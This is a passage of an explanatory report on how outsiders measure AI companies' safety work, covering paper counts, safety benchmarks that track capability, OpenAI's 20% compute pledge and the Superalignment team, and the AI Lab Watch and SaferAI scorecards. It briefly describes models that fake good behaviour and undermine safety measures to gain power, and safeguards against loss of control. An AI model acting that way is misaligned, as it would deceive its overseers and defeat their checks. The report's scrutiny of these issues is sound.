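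Companies also have reasons to keep safety research private, which would lower the published share. Delaney and colleagues point out that some of it would help competitors build better products, and some would show attackers how to defeat a company's defences. Interpretability research usually raises fewer of these problems, which may be part of the reason it makes up 24% of the companies' safety papers.

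Delaney and colleagues tried to allow for unpublished work by asking how research in each subfield could help a company improve its reputation, comply with regulation and make its products more useful. They concluded that three subfields might progress slowly without outside help: the safety of interacting AI systems, systems that are safe by design, and deliberately built examples of misbehaving models. This method assesses companies' incentives and does not measure how much research they left unpublished.

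Differences in where companies publish can also distort comparisons between them. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Lennart Finke had a language model classify the titles of 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. Safety's share of these publications appeared to be falling at Anthropic, rising at OpenAI and rising slightly at Google DeepMind.

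The fall at Anthropic surprised Finke, who suggested that its product teams might have become more vocal. One reader pointed out that the search had missed many of Anthropic's safety posts because they appeared only on a separate website. Another noted that Google DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific research unrelated to its chatbots, which lowers its safety share. The same reader said that none of the three companies publishes most of its work on language-model capabilities. Finke's results are therefore better evidence of the companies' publishing habits than of their priorities.

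### Papers of unequal size

Adjusting for authorship does little to correct for the differing sizes of papers, because it divides credit for each paper among institutions but still counts every paper as one, however much work went into it. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, Strauss and colleagues credited OpenAI with half a paper. Their adjusted safety shares were 16% for companies and 12% for universities, close to the unadjusted ones.

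How a count assigns credit can matter more for individual companies. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* credits Google DeepMind with 107 safety papers if one author from the company is enough, but 42 if its researchers must have led the work. Counts also differ in whom they include under "Google DeepMind". Strauss and colleagues combined Google with DeepMind throughout, while Delaney and colleagues left out Google Brain until it merged with DeepMind in 2023.

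Citation counts give more weight to influential papers. In the adjusted figures for all generative-AI research, OpenAI had only 64 papers, but they averaged 278 citations each, compared with 22 for the universities' papers. These averages can depend on very few papers. The data included only an earlier version of OpenAI's paper on training GPT-3 with human feedback, with no recorded citations. The paper's roughly 13,000 citations would have raised OpenAI's total of 17,709 by almost three quarters. Citations also measure how useful other researchers found a paper, which may have little to do with how much effort it took or how much it improved safety.

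Expert judgement could be a better guide to quality. Stein-Perlman, who also produced AI Lab Watch, compiled a *List of AI safety papers from companies, 2023–2024* and planned to ask safety researchers to score each paper. He dropped the scoring plan largely because he expected trouble finding enough scorers.

### Safety research that tracks capability

Even a complete count of safety papers would include some work that mainly makes models more capable. Ren and colleagues measured how closely scores on safety tests are related to capability, and found that many of them rise with it.

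The researchers took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation between the models, so the researchers used it as a measure of general capability.

Next, Ren and colleagues ranked the models by general capability and by their score on each safety test, with higher scores always meaning safer. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, 0% that they are unrelated and −100% that one is the reverse of the other. The researchers treated any correlation below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

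| What the safety test rewards | Name of test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about long texts (used in research on supervising advanced AI) | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving the kind of answers people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Treating social groups equally in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
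| Resisting prompts designed to bypass safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Not repeating the user's own opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

Results on around half of the safety tests were closely tied to general capability, so a company could improve them simply by training a larger model. On some of the other tests, more capable models did worse.

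Differences in safety training are unlikely to explain most of the correlation between capability and safety scores. The companies with the most capable models may also do the most safety training, in which case the two scores would rise together even if safety research caused the safety gains. But Ren and colleagues also tested 27 base models, which have not had the further training that turns a model into a chatbot, and the correlation was still 69.7% for TruthfulQA and 64.2% for MT-Bench.

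However, the study examined tests, and a paper that uses a capability-related test can still contribute to safety. The Brier score, for example, measures both how accurate a model's answers are and how well its confidence matches its accuracy. If researchers try two methods on the same model, they can use the score to see which one makes the model's confidence more realistic. Across different models, the score almost entirely measures accuracy, with a correlation of 95.5%. Ren and colleagues accept that holding the model constant can help, but argue that researchers tend to abandon such rules once a test becomes popular.

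There is also evidence that some safety work does not improve capability. Stanford HAI describes recent research in which improving safety reduced accuracy. This trade-off suggests that safety research is not just capability research under another name.

Ren and colleagues describe how capability research comes to be labeled as safety research, which may be the part of their study most relevant to counting papers. They argue that people tend to assume research is about safety if it comes from a safety team or a well-known safety researcher. They add that companies want to look responsible and that researchers may describe their work as safety research to attract grants. A language model that sorts papers by title and abstract relies on researchers' descriptions of their own work, so its classifications are likely to reflect any exaggeration.

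*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* counted 2,328 conference papers on safety, including 457 on alignment training and 164 on scalable oversight, which is the supervision of AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Scores on the usual tests in both areas closely track capability. As a rough adjustment, removing all 621 papers would reduce the safety share of conference papers from 4.2% to 3.1%, though this would undercount safety research if some of them made models safer in ways that the tests missed. Interpretability was the largest subfield, with 657 papers, but it had no well-established tests for Ren and colleagues to examine.

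## Shares of staff, computing power and money

Figures for staff, computing power and money would show how much effort lies behind an organisation's papers, but companies seldom publish them.

The few available figures come mainly from company statements, survey answers and press reports. Company statements may describe only promises. Researchers can ask every company the same survey question, but companies can leave it blank. Reporters can learn things from insiders that a company would not announce, but the insiders are often anonymous and may have fallen out with their employer. Outsiders can also estimate the size of a safety team from the names on its papers, but this misses people who don't publish.

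### OpenAI's promise of 20%

The best-known figure is for computing power, or "compute". In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date" (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023).

OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured "to date", meaning by July 2023, not any it acquired later. The South China Morning Post reported that OpenAI would dedicate 20% of the computing power "it has secured over the next four years", which readers could take to include future purchases. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, also left out the qualification in a comment quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), saying that "20% of compute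 is not a small amount".

The announcement was less clear about who would get the computing power. OpenAI first mentioned the 20% in the same sentence as the new team. It later said that the 20% was for solving superintelligence alignment, that Superalignment was its main research bet on that problem, and that it expected many teams to contribute. It gave no yearly schedule.

### How a fixed amount becomes a smaller share

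Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in the first year and set aside 20 of them for safety. If its total doubled every year, it would have 800 units in the fourth year. OpenAI could keep its promise in full by still setting aside 20 units, but safety's share would have fallen from 20% to 2.5%.

The promise is also vague because it had no schedule. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites a person familiar with the team's work who said the team never learned how OpenAI would calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the total in the fourth year. The table applies these three readings to the same example and shows safety's share of all computing power in each year.

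| Reading of the promise | Year 1 (100 units) | Year 2 (200 units) | Year 3 (400 units) | Year 4 (800 units) | All four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units every year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 5.3% |
| 5 units every year | 5% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| 1 unit a year for three years, then 17 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 2.1% | 1.3% |

The doubling is an illustration, but any fast growth has the same effect. Even on the most generous reading, about a twentieth of the computing power in this example goes to safety over the four years.

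### What the team received

Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that OpenAI never gave the team close to 20% of the computing power secured by July 2023. The team received far less through OpenAI's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for more between reviews, but senior managers routinely turned the team down. In December 2023 the team published experiments on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one of the sources said a lack of computing power held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

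The only figure for how much computing power the team received comes from an April 2026 *New Yorker* investigation. According to Tech Brew's summary, the team got about 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. It is unclear from the summary whether this is a percentage of the computing power secured by July 2023 or of a later, larger total. If it refers to the July 2023 amount, the team received less than half of what it was due even under the 5%-a-year reading.

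These reports do not strictly prove that OpenAI had broken its promise by May 2024, because more than three of the four years remained. An allocation of 1% or 2% would fit the third reading, in which nearly all the computing power comes in the last year. But a company planning to give the team much more computing power later would have had little reason to keep refusing the team's smaller requests.

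Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their jobs or their shares in OpenAI. But they agreed that there was a shortage, and Leike confirmed it under his own name when he resigned, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The sources disagreed about when it began. Five said it worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another said the team had been short of computing power from the start. This disagreement matters for explaining the shortage but casts little doubt on its existence.

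The team lasted less than a year. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Goldman (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI would fold the team into its broader research. Fortune (2024) named eight more people who had left by late August, including John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders. A list of departures is a poor substitute for a headcount, though, because it omits anyone OpenAI hired or transferred in the meantime.

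### OpenAI's reply

In July 2024, a group of US senators wrote to OpenAI about its pledge to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to safety research. Their letter, published by Senator Schatz's office, asked what steps the company was taking to meet the pledge and, if it was not meeting it, what percentage it was dedicating. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would continue to uphold its promise "over multiple years", BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. The next day Altman wrote, in a post reproduced by NDTV, that the commitment was to "safety efforts across the entire company". Neither man said what percentage safety was receiving at the time.

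The original announcement supports part of this reply. OpenAI had said many teams would contribute, so it did not have to give the whole 20% to Superalignment. But it had promised the computing power specifically for superintelligence alignment, and had described the new team's work as an addition to its existing efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safer.

"Safety efforts across the entire company" could include those existing efforts, and even training on human feedback, which OpenAI said in 2023 would not work on superintelligent systems. Under a definition this broad, OpenAI might have reached 20% without giving any safety researcher more computing power.

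### What companies say about their safety teams

A questionnaire for the 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index asked companies to list every team that focused primarily on technical safety research, with the approximate number of full-time technical staff in each. Companies were to count each person once, under their main team, and to distinguish immediate product safety, such as training on human feedback, from longer-term research, such as interpretability. Full answers would have let readers calculate safety headcounts using either a broad or a narrow definition of safety research.

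Only Z.ai gave a number, reporting ten or more technical staff in its Safety Center. They work on immediate product safety, including detecting unsafe content and defending against attempts to bypass safeguards, so a count limited to longer-term research might be zero. Z.ai's answer also didn't include its total technical staff, so the share working on safety can't be calculated.

OpenAI named two leaders and listed eight subteams and projects, including work on interpretability, dangerous capability evaluations and oversight of AI systems. Anthropic listed teams for alignment science, interpretability, safeguards and "frontier red team" work, which probes advanced models for dangerous abilities, and said there were more. Meta named an AI security team and another that covers preparedness, red teaming and alignment. None of the three gave a headcount. Google DeepMind returned the questionnaire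 but appears to have left this question blank.

The number of teams is a poor guide to the number of people. A company could divide the same 40 researchers into two teams or eight, and some entries on OpenAI's list are projects that may share staff.

Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not return the questionnaire. From other evidence, the Future of Life Institute concluded that Alibaba Cloud's Qwen model team and its security team were both involved in safety work. It found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. Some xAI staff may still have worked on safety, but the company could easily have described any such team in the questionnaire.

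### Money and computing power in 2026

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and American nonprofits must file public tax returns. According to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026), the nonprofit's reported expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, the year OpenAI set up its for-profit business. Since then, the filings have been of little use for estimating how much the whole organisation spends on research, let alone on safety.

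Most of the sums OpenAI has announced more recently are grants to outsiders. In February 2026 it promised $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent research created by the UK AI Security Institute. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* puts the fund's total at more than $34 million, so OpenAI's contribution was roughly a fifth. The money is clearly for safety research, but the amount doesn't show how much OpenAI spends on its own safety teams.

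In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, pledged $1 billion in grants over the following year. OpenAI cited this pledge when the Future of Life Institute asked whether it had a plan for keeping AGI controllable, safe and beneficial. It described "AI resilience", which includes independent testing and basic safety research, as a core focus of the grants, but did not say in its answer how much would go to safety research. WTOP News reported that the grants will also support medical research and work on how AI affects jobs and children's mental health.

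The same answer mentioned that Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI cofounder, had moved to the foundation to lead its work on AI resilience. The appointment may reflect the foundation's priorities, but one person's move barely changes the share of OpenAI's staff who work on safety.

In August 2026 OpenAI gave a figure for computing power that resembles the 2023 pledge but measures an addition to monitored work rather than a share of the total. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that a new system for monitoring the company's riskiest work adds about 20% to the computing power used by whatever it covers. If the system covered everything, monitoring would take 20 units for every 100 units of ordinary work, or about 17% of the total. If it covered a tenth of the work, monitoring would take 2 units for every 100, or about 2% of the total.

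Since OpenAI reserved the system for its riskiest work, the true share is probably well below 17%. The figure also covers running a safeguard rather than researching new ones. It does show that some safety measures directly use computing power, which is an assumption of the race model.

The table grades the figures by source and lists what else a reader would need to calculate a safety share.

| Figure | Source | Strength of the evidence | What is missing |
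|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of computing power secured by July 2023 | Company statement | Strong for the promise, none for delivery | A schedule and a record of use |
| 1% to 2% of computing power for Superalignment | Press report, second-hand | Moderate, since other reports agree that the amount was small | The total used, and the amount other safety teams received |
| About 25 people remaining on Superalignment in May 2024 | Press report | Fairly strong | Other safety staff and total staff |
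| Ten or more safety staff at Z.ai in 2026 | Survey answer | Moderate, with no outside check | Total technical staff |
| $7.5 million for outside alignment research | Company statement | Strong for the promise | OpenAI's internal safety spending and research budget |
| $1 billion in OpenAI Foundation grants | Foundation statement | Strong for the promise | The part for safety research |
| 20% extra computing power for monitored work | Company statement | Moderate, with no outside check | How much work OpenAI monitors |

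### How much should companies spend?

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio et al., 2024) called for at least one third of AI research budgets to go to safety. Nobody knows how much research it would take to make advanced AI safe, so any such minimum is a judgement about priorities rather than an estimate of what is needed.

The 20% pledge covered only computing power, and only the amount secured by one date, so it isn't directly comparable with this minimum, which applies to the whole research budget. Suppose a company spends $7 billion a year on computing power for research and $3 billion on researchers. If safety gets 20% of the computing power and 10% of the staff spending, it receives $1.4 billion plus $0.3 billion, or 17% of the budget, which is about half of the proposed minimum. None of the companies has disclosed enough for outsiders to do this calculation with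 real figures.

A minimum would also encourage companies to define safety research broadly. With a broader definition, the company in the earlier example could raise its safety share of staff from 10% to 30%, almost one third, without reassigning anyone.

### Does spending matter if the work is spread out?

A common objection to all these measures is that they track resources rather than effectiveness. A small team with a good idea may do more for safety than a large team with a bad one. Safety researchers may also achieve more when they work alongside the people who build the models, because they can influence a model before it is finished. A separate team may develop a good method and then fail to persuade anyone to use it.

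OpenAI made this kind of change when it moved the Superalignment researchers into its broader research division. In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes saw a possible benefit but accepted that critics had good reason to doubt whether the new structure would give safety enough priority. The questionnaire counted staff by their main team, so it would miss an engineer on a product team who spends half of each week on safety.

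Spending a very low share of resources on safety can prevent good results, even though a high share does not guarantee them. Experiments on large models need a lot of computing power, and members of the Superalignment team had ideas that they reportedly could not test without it. The share is therefore more useful for identifying neglect than for ranking companies that all spend substantial amounts on safety.

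Safety work is harder to count when it is spread across a company, but it can still be counted. Two engineers who each spend half their time on safety count as one full-time researcher. OpenAI was already dividing computing power among its teams every quarter, so its managers must have had some of the necessary figures. A company that spreads safety work across its product teams could publish the hours and computing power they spend on it, along with its definition of safety work. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether everyone at the company works on safety or hardly anyone does.

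## AI Lab Watch, a weighted scorecard by one researcher

Companies publish much more about their safety practices than about their safety budgets, and AI Lab Watch scored them on those practices. Zach Stein-Perlman launched the website on 30 April 2024. He had collected actions that leading AI companies could take to make AI safer, then used public information to judge how far each company had carried them out. Stein-Perlman (2024) wrote in *Introducing AI Lab Watch* that the project was "just me", with no funding and no links to any organisation.

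On 26 May 2025 Stein-Perlman announced a new version on his blog, with content he had redone from scratch. It covered seven companies.

### Categories and weights

Each criterion on the scorecard is something a company could do. Stein-Perlman grouped the criteria into seven categories and gave each criterion and category a weight. The weights reflect both how important he thinks an item currently is for safety and how much the available evidence on it reveals about a company, so an important item that is hard to observe can get a low weight.

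His main worry is that powerful AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, and the categories follow from it.

| Category | What companies should do | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Test models for dangerous capabilities and prepare to check how they will behave when the stakes are high | 27% |
| Scheming risk prevention | Prepare for models that fake good behaviour and undermine safety measures to gain power | 21% |
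| Boosting safety research | Do and publish research on extreme risks, and help outside researchers | 14% |
| Misuse prevention | Prepare to stop customers using models to cause a catastrophe | 12% |
| Preparation for extreme security | Prepare to protect models and code from the world's most capable hackers | 12% |
| Sharing information on risks | Tell others about incidents, risks and capabilities | 8% |
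| Planning | Plan for dangerous capabilities to arrive soon and for safety to be difficult | 6% |

The next table shows the scores that AI Lab Watch (2025) gave as of 13 July 2025.

| Category | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 44% | 29% | 32% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Scheming risk prevention | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
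| Boosting safety research | 68% | 56% | 37% | 28% | 0% | 15% | 8% |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 4% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Preparation for extreme security | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sharing information on risks | 35% | 13% | 32% | 0% | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Planning | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| **Weighted total** | **27%** | **21%** | **17%** | **5%** | **3%** | **3%** | **1%** |

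Stein-Perlman made small changes after July. In the version he left online, every score in the five most heavily weighted categories is within five points of its July value.

A reader of *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, his post about the rebuilt site, asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% meant. Each score is the percentage of the points on his list that a company earned, so Anthropic's 27% does not measure how safe its models are or how much of its effort goes to safety. He says the list is not exhaustive, so even a company with full marks might not be safe.

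### How much the weights matter

To calculate a company's total, multiply its score in each category by the category's weight and add the results. For OpenAI, taking the categories in the order of the table:

(0.27 × 32) + (0.21 × 2) + (0.14 × 37) + (0.12 × 5) + (0.12 × 0) + (0.08 × 32) + (0.06 × 0)

= 8.64 + 0.42 + 5.18 + 0.60 + 0 + 2.56 + 0 = 17.4

This rounds to the published 17%.

A reader who thinks that governments will have to control AI and need warning of its dangers might raise the weight for sharing information from 8% to 30%. The other six weights then shrink in proportion, from a combined 92% to 70%. OpenAI's points from those six categories fall from 14.84 to 11.3, but it gets 9.6 points for sharing information, so its total rises to 20.9%. Google DeepMind, which scored only 13% for sharing information, falls from 21% to 19.1%, below OpenAI. xAI rises from 3% to 9% and passes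 Meta.

That is a large change to one weight, and most disputes about the weights would change the scores less. If all seven categories counted equally, Anthropic would get 26%, Google DeepMind 20% and OpenAI 15%, almost the same as under the original weights. No set of category weights could put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic, because OpenAI scored lower in every category. Google DeepMind scored higher than Anthropic on planning, but planning would have to count for about 39% of the total for the two to tie.

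The scores within the categories affect the totals more than the weights do. Preventing scheming has the second-highest weight, but it adds less than two points to any total because no company scored above 8% for it. Risk assessment and safety research together have 41% of the weight and supply about three quarters or more of the points for each of the top three companies. Companies also publish the most in these two categories, as test reports and papers.

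The total is therefore a poor measure of the balance between safety and capability research. The closest category, safety research, covers what a company contributes but not what share of its work that is. If Anthropic doubled its capability research and changed nothing else, nothing in the seven categories would require lowering its score.

### Do the test reports support the companies' claims?

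A company can publish a long report on its dangerous capability evaluations without showing that its model is safe. Stein-Perlman launched a companion website, AISafetyClaims.org, to compare companies' conclusions from their tests with the results they reported. He said in *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* that it was more or less the only such analysis he knew of.

One of his main examples was OpenAI's report on o3, a model it released in 2025. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model reached the "high" risk threshold if it could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of doing so, which implied that o3 was still below the threshold.

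OpenAI reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. It said o3's performance on one was approaching saturation, where scores are too high to distinguish between strong models. On the other three, o3 matched or clearly beat human experts. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), Stein-Perlman objected that OpenAI never explained why such results were compatible with o3 being below the threshold, or said what result would have changed its mind.

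The criticism does not show that o3 was dangerous. OpenAI's conclusion may have been right, since a model can do well on a written test and still be unable to guide a novice through months of laboratory work, but the four tests did not justify it. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that the problem was widespread, with AI models quickly approaching perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests of this kind and clearly outscoring the experts.

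Stein-Perlman also thought that companies often underestimated their models by testing them badly. They might withhold useful tools or allow only one attempt at a task when a real user could try several times. Google DeepMind originally reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, but got about 0.72 when it recalculated the score to allow for several attempts.

Anthropic reported that an older version of its Claude model scored 21% on some AI research tasks, but METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had measured 51% for the same version. Anthropic said the two scores were not directly comparable because of differences in infrastructure. Stein-Perlman called his examples of poor testing "cherry-picked" because companies published too little for a systematic analysis. The examples show that the choice of method can greatly change a result, but not how often companies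 choose poor methods.

By August 2025 the companies had changed their argument. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI now said that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities, but that their safeguards would stop extremists from using those capabilities. Outsiders checking whether a model was safe now had to judge the safeguards as well as the test scores.

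### One judge or a panel

The main argument for Stein-Perlman's approach over the Future of Life Institute's panel is that readers can see where they disagree with him. A reader who thinks he undervalues information about risks can change one number and recalculate the totals. If a panelist simply gives a company a C, readers can't tell whether the panelist thought its testing was poor or thought testing was unimportant.

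A single judge is also more likely to apply the same standard to every company. Two panel members may agree on the facts and still give different grades because they have different ideas of what a C means.

However, when a panel's members disagree widely about a company, readers know to treat the average with caution. AI Lab Watch had no second rater, so its reliability is unknown, and an exact figure such as 44% may seem more precise than it is. A panel could also publish its weights, which would make its grades as easy to recalculate as Stein-Perlman's. The case for explicit weights is therefore stronger than the case for having only one judge.

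Stein-Perlman shared some of the doubts about his numbers. He wrote on the site that the scores and weights were "largely judgment calls" and that he endorsed the words more than the numbers. In his post on the new version, he said he saw the scorecard mostly as a collection of information. When a reader asked why it had so many numbers in that case, he replied that they were much better than nothing and better than any existing substitute. One of the site's designers added that the numbers helped readers decide which parts of a lot of text to read.

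### Objections to the scorecard

Early critics of the 2024 version thought it focused too much on AI systems escaping human control and wasn't open enough about that focus. The 2025 version still gives scheming almost twice the weight of misuse, but swapping the two weights would change each company's total by less than one point, because nearly all the scores in both categories are very low.

The choice of criteria is harder to correct, since readers can change a weight but can't score companies on something he never assessed. The early critics wanted companies scored on how they responded to proposed laws, for example, and none of the seven categories covers this. He warned that even *What AI companies should do*, his October 2024 list of the actions he would prioritise, was incomplete and that some details might be wrong.

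Stein-Perlman's opinion of the companies could also have influenced the scores. In 2024, in *Zach Stein-Perlman's Shortform*, he called Anthropic the best of the leading companies on safety, and the scorecard put it first. The same evidence may have led to both his opinion and the score. Changing the category weights can't show whether the scores are biased, because any bias would be in the choice of criteria or in the scores themselves. A sceptic would have to check the individual entries, and the site let readers click on any score to see the details behind it.

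The scorecard's dependence on public text is a bigger problem, particularly for security, because companies have good reason to keep their defences secret. OpenAI and Microsoft both scored 0% for extreme security. Early critics had objected that large technology companies have far more experience of protecting their systems than young AI companies do. Ordinary corporate security may still fall well short of the scorecard's standard of protection against the most capable hacking organisations. But an outsider can't tell from a zero whether a company has made no preparations or has kept them private.

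Stein-Perlman gave risk assessment the highest weight, yet two weeks after releasing the new version of the scorecard he wrote that he didn't expect the results of dangerous capability tests to affect companies' decisions much in practice. "Maybe dangerous capability evals don't really matter," he added. The two positions are compatible if he gave risk assessment that weight partly because it provides a lot of evidence about companies, but then the weight partly reflects how easily outsiders can observe it.

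### The end of the updates

The scorecard depended on one person, Stein-Perlman. At the launch, he hoped to find an institution to house it and planned to keep it up to date. But he later put a notice on the site saying that he had stopped maintaining it as of September 2025 and might return or hand it to someone else. The Future of Life Institute, which has reused his list of safety papers, dates the last update to 15 September.

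Stein-Perlman gave no reason in the notice. He may simply have moved to other work, since he now describes his job as research on priorities for longtermist philanthropy, which is giving meant to benefit people far in the future.

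## SaferAI's ratings of companies' safety frameworks

AI Lab Watch scored companies in areas ranging from test reports to security. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, now rates only one kind of document, their safety frameworks. Its ratings are much more detailed than AI Lab Watch's about what companies have promised, but they provide less information about what companies do.

### What a safety framework contains

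A safety framework is mostly a set of if-then rules. If a model gains a certain dangerous capability, the company must have certain safeguards in place before it goes further. *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* compares the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The three frameworks have a similar structure but use different terms for the capabilities that trigger safeguards. Anthropic has "Capability Thresholds", Google DeepMind has "Critical Capability Levels", and OpenAI sorts capabilities into "High" and "Critical".

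One threshold in Amazon's framework, for example, concerns cyberattacks. A model reaches this threshold if it would enable a moderately skilled person, such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking, to discover valuable new security flaws and automate attacks on them. The model's help must go beyond what the person could get from an internet search or other public tools.

Amazon ties two kinds of safeguard to this threshold. Safety measures, such as refusing harmful requests, should stop users from drawing out the dangerous capability. Security measures should stop anyone from stealing the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) or removing its protections. Amazon says it will then retest the model and will not release it until the safeguards are good enough.

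Companies' frameworks also set out when they test models, who oversees the process and how they will revise the document. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists all three as common features, but notes that some companies, such as NVIDIA and Cohere, emphasise risks in particular areas of use rather than only catastrophes.

### Standards from older industries

Chow (2024) reported in TIME that SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, wanted a clear standard for how AI companies handle risk. SaferAI looked for one in industries that had managed serious risks for decades, such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. It argued in *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* that these industries had produced a mature body of knowledge, but that the leading AI companies did not explicitly draw on it in their frameworks.

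SaferAI's researchers later wrote up the ratings as an academic study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). The study scored 12 companies on 65 criteria, grouped into four dimensions that each counted for a quarter of the total.

| Dimension | Parts, with their share of the dimension |
|---|---|
| Risk identification | Covering known risks (40%), searching for unknown risks (20%), working out how each risk could lead to harm (40%) |
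| Risk analysis and evaluation | Setting the maximum acceptable risk (35%), turning it into thresholds and rules (65%) |
| Risk treatment | Safeguards (50%), monitoring and reporting (50%) |
| Risk governance | Decision-making (25%), advice and challenge (20%), audit (20%), oversight (20%), culture (10%), transparency (5%) |

For risk identification, a company should explain step by step how its models could contribute to a disaster. Meta scored highest on this part because it described specific scenarios, such as a fully automated attack on a well-defended corporate network.

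For risk analysis and evaluation, a company should first set the most risk it is willing to accept, ideally as a probability and an amount of harm, such as less than a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage. It should then set pairs of thresholds, one for the model's capabilities and one for how well the safeguards must work at that level. If the safeguards fall short, the company should stop development or deployment until it has fixed them.

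Risk treatment covers safeguards, including security against theft, protection against misuse, and evidence that a model will not cause harm by acting against its developer's intentions. Half the marks in this dimension are for checking that the tests and safeguards still work as models and threats change.

Risk governance covers who is responsible for each risk, who can challenge the managers and whether anyone independent checks their work. It also covers whistleblower protection and safety drills.

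Each criterion gets one of seven scores:

- 0%: the company does not mention it.
- 10%: the company barely acknowledges it.
- 25%: the company addresses part of it, with few details.
- 50%: the company has a structured approach with important gaps.
- 75%: the company covers it in detail, with minor gaps.
- 90%: the company covers it excellently.
- 100%: the company meets the highest possible standard.

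Firm commitments earn more than optional ones, so "we will" scores higher than "we may consider".

### Scores since 2024

SaferAI published its first ratings in October 2024 and ranked xAI last. It graded companies out of 5, counted scores above 4 as strong, and found every company far below that level. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported that SaferAI switched to percentages and 65 criteria in July 2025.

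Multiplying the old grades by 20 would not make them comparable with the new ones, because SaferAI also changed which evidence it considered. In 2024 it used all of a company's public documents, including research papers and reports on new models. It later considered only the frameworks, partly because large companies publish more and partly because a paper may describe something a company did only once. For instance, Anthropic had published research in 2022 on searching for unknown dangers, but Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the company still searched for them.

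Anthropic and Google DeepMind received lower ratings in July 2025 than in October 2024. Their risk management may not have gotten worse, since both publish a lot of safety research that SaferAI no longer counted.

The July 2025 scores were 35% for Anthropic, 33% for OpenAI, 22% for Meta, 20% for Google DeepMind and 18% for xAI. The academic study used the same scale and gave almost the same results.

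| Company | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 24% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 22% | 18% |
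| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 17% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |

G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, came third. SaferAI had helped to write its framework, as the study discloses.

All 12 companies had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish a framework. Six others, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), had made the same promise but not kept it. They are not in the table, so Cohere is last only among companies that published a framework.

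No company scored above 10% for searching for unknown risks, and none reached 25% for setting a maximum acceptable risk. The median score for safeguards against loss of control over AI systems was 6%, because most companies either did not address the problem or described research they hoped to do.

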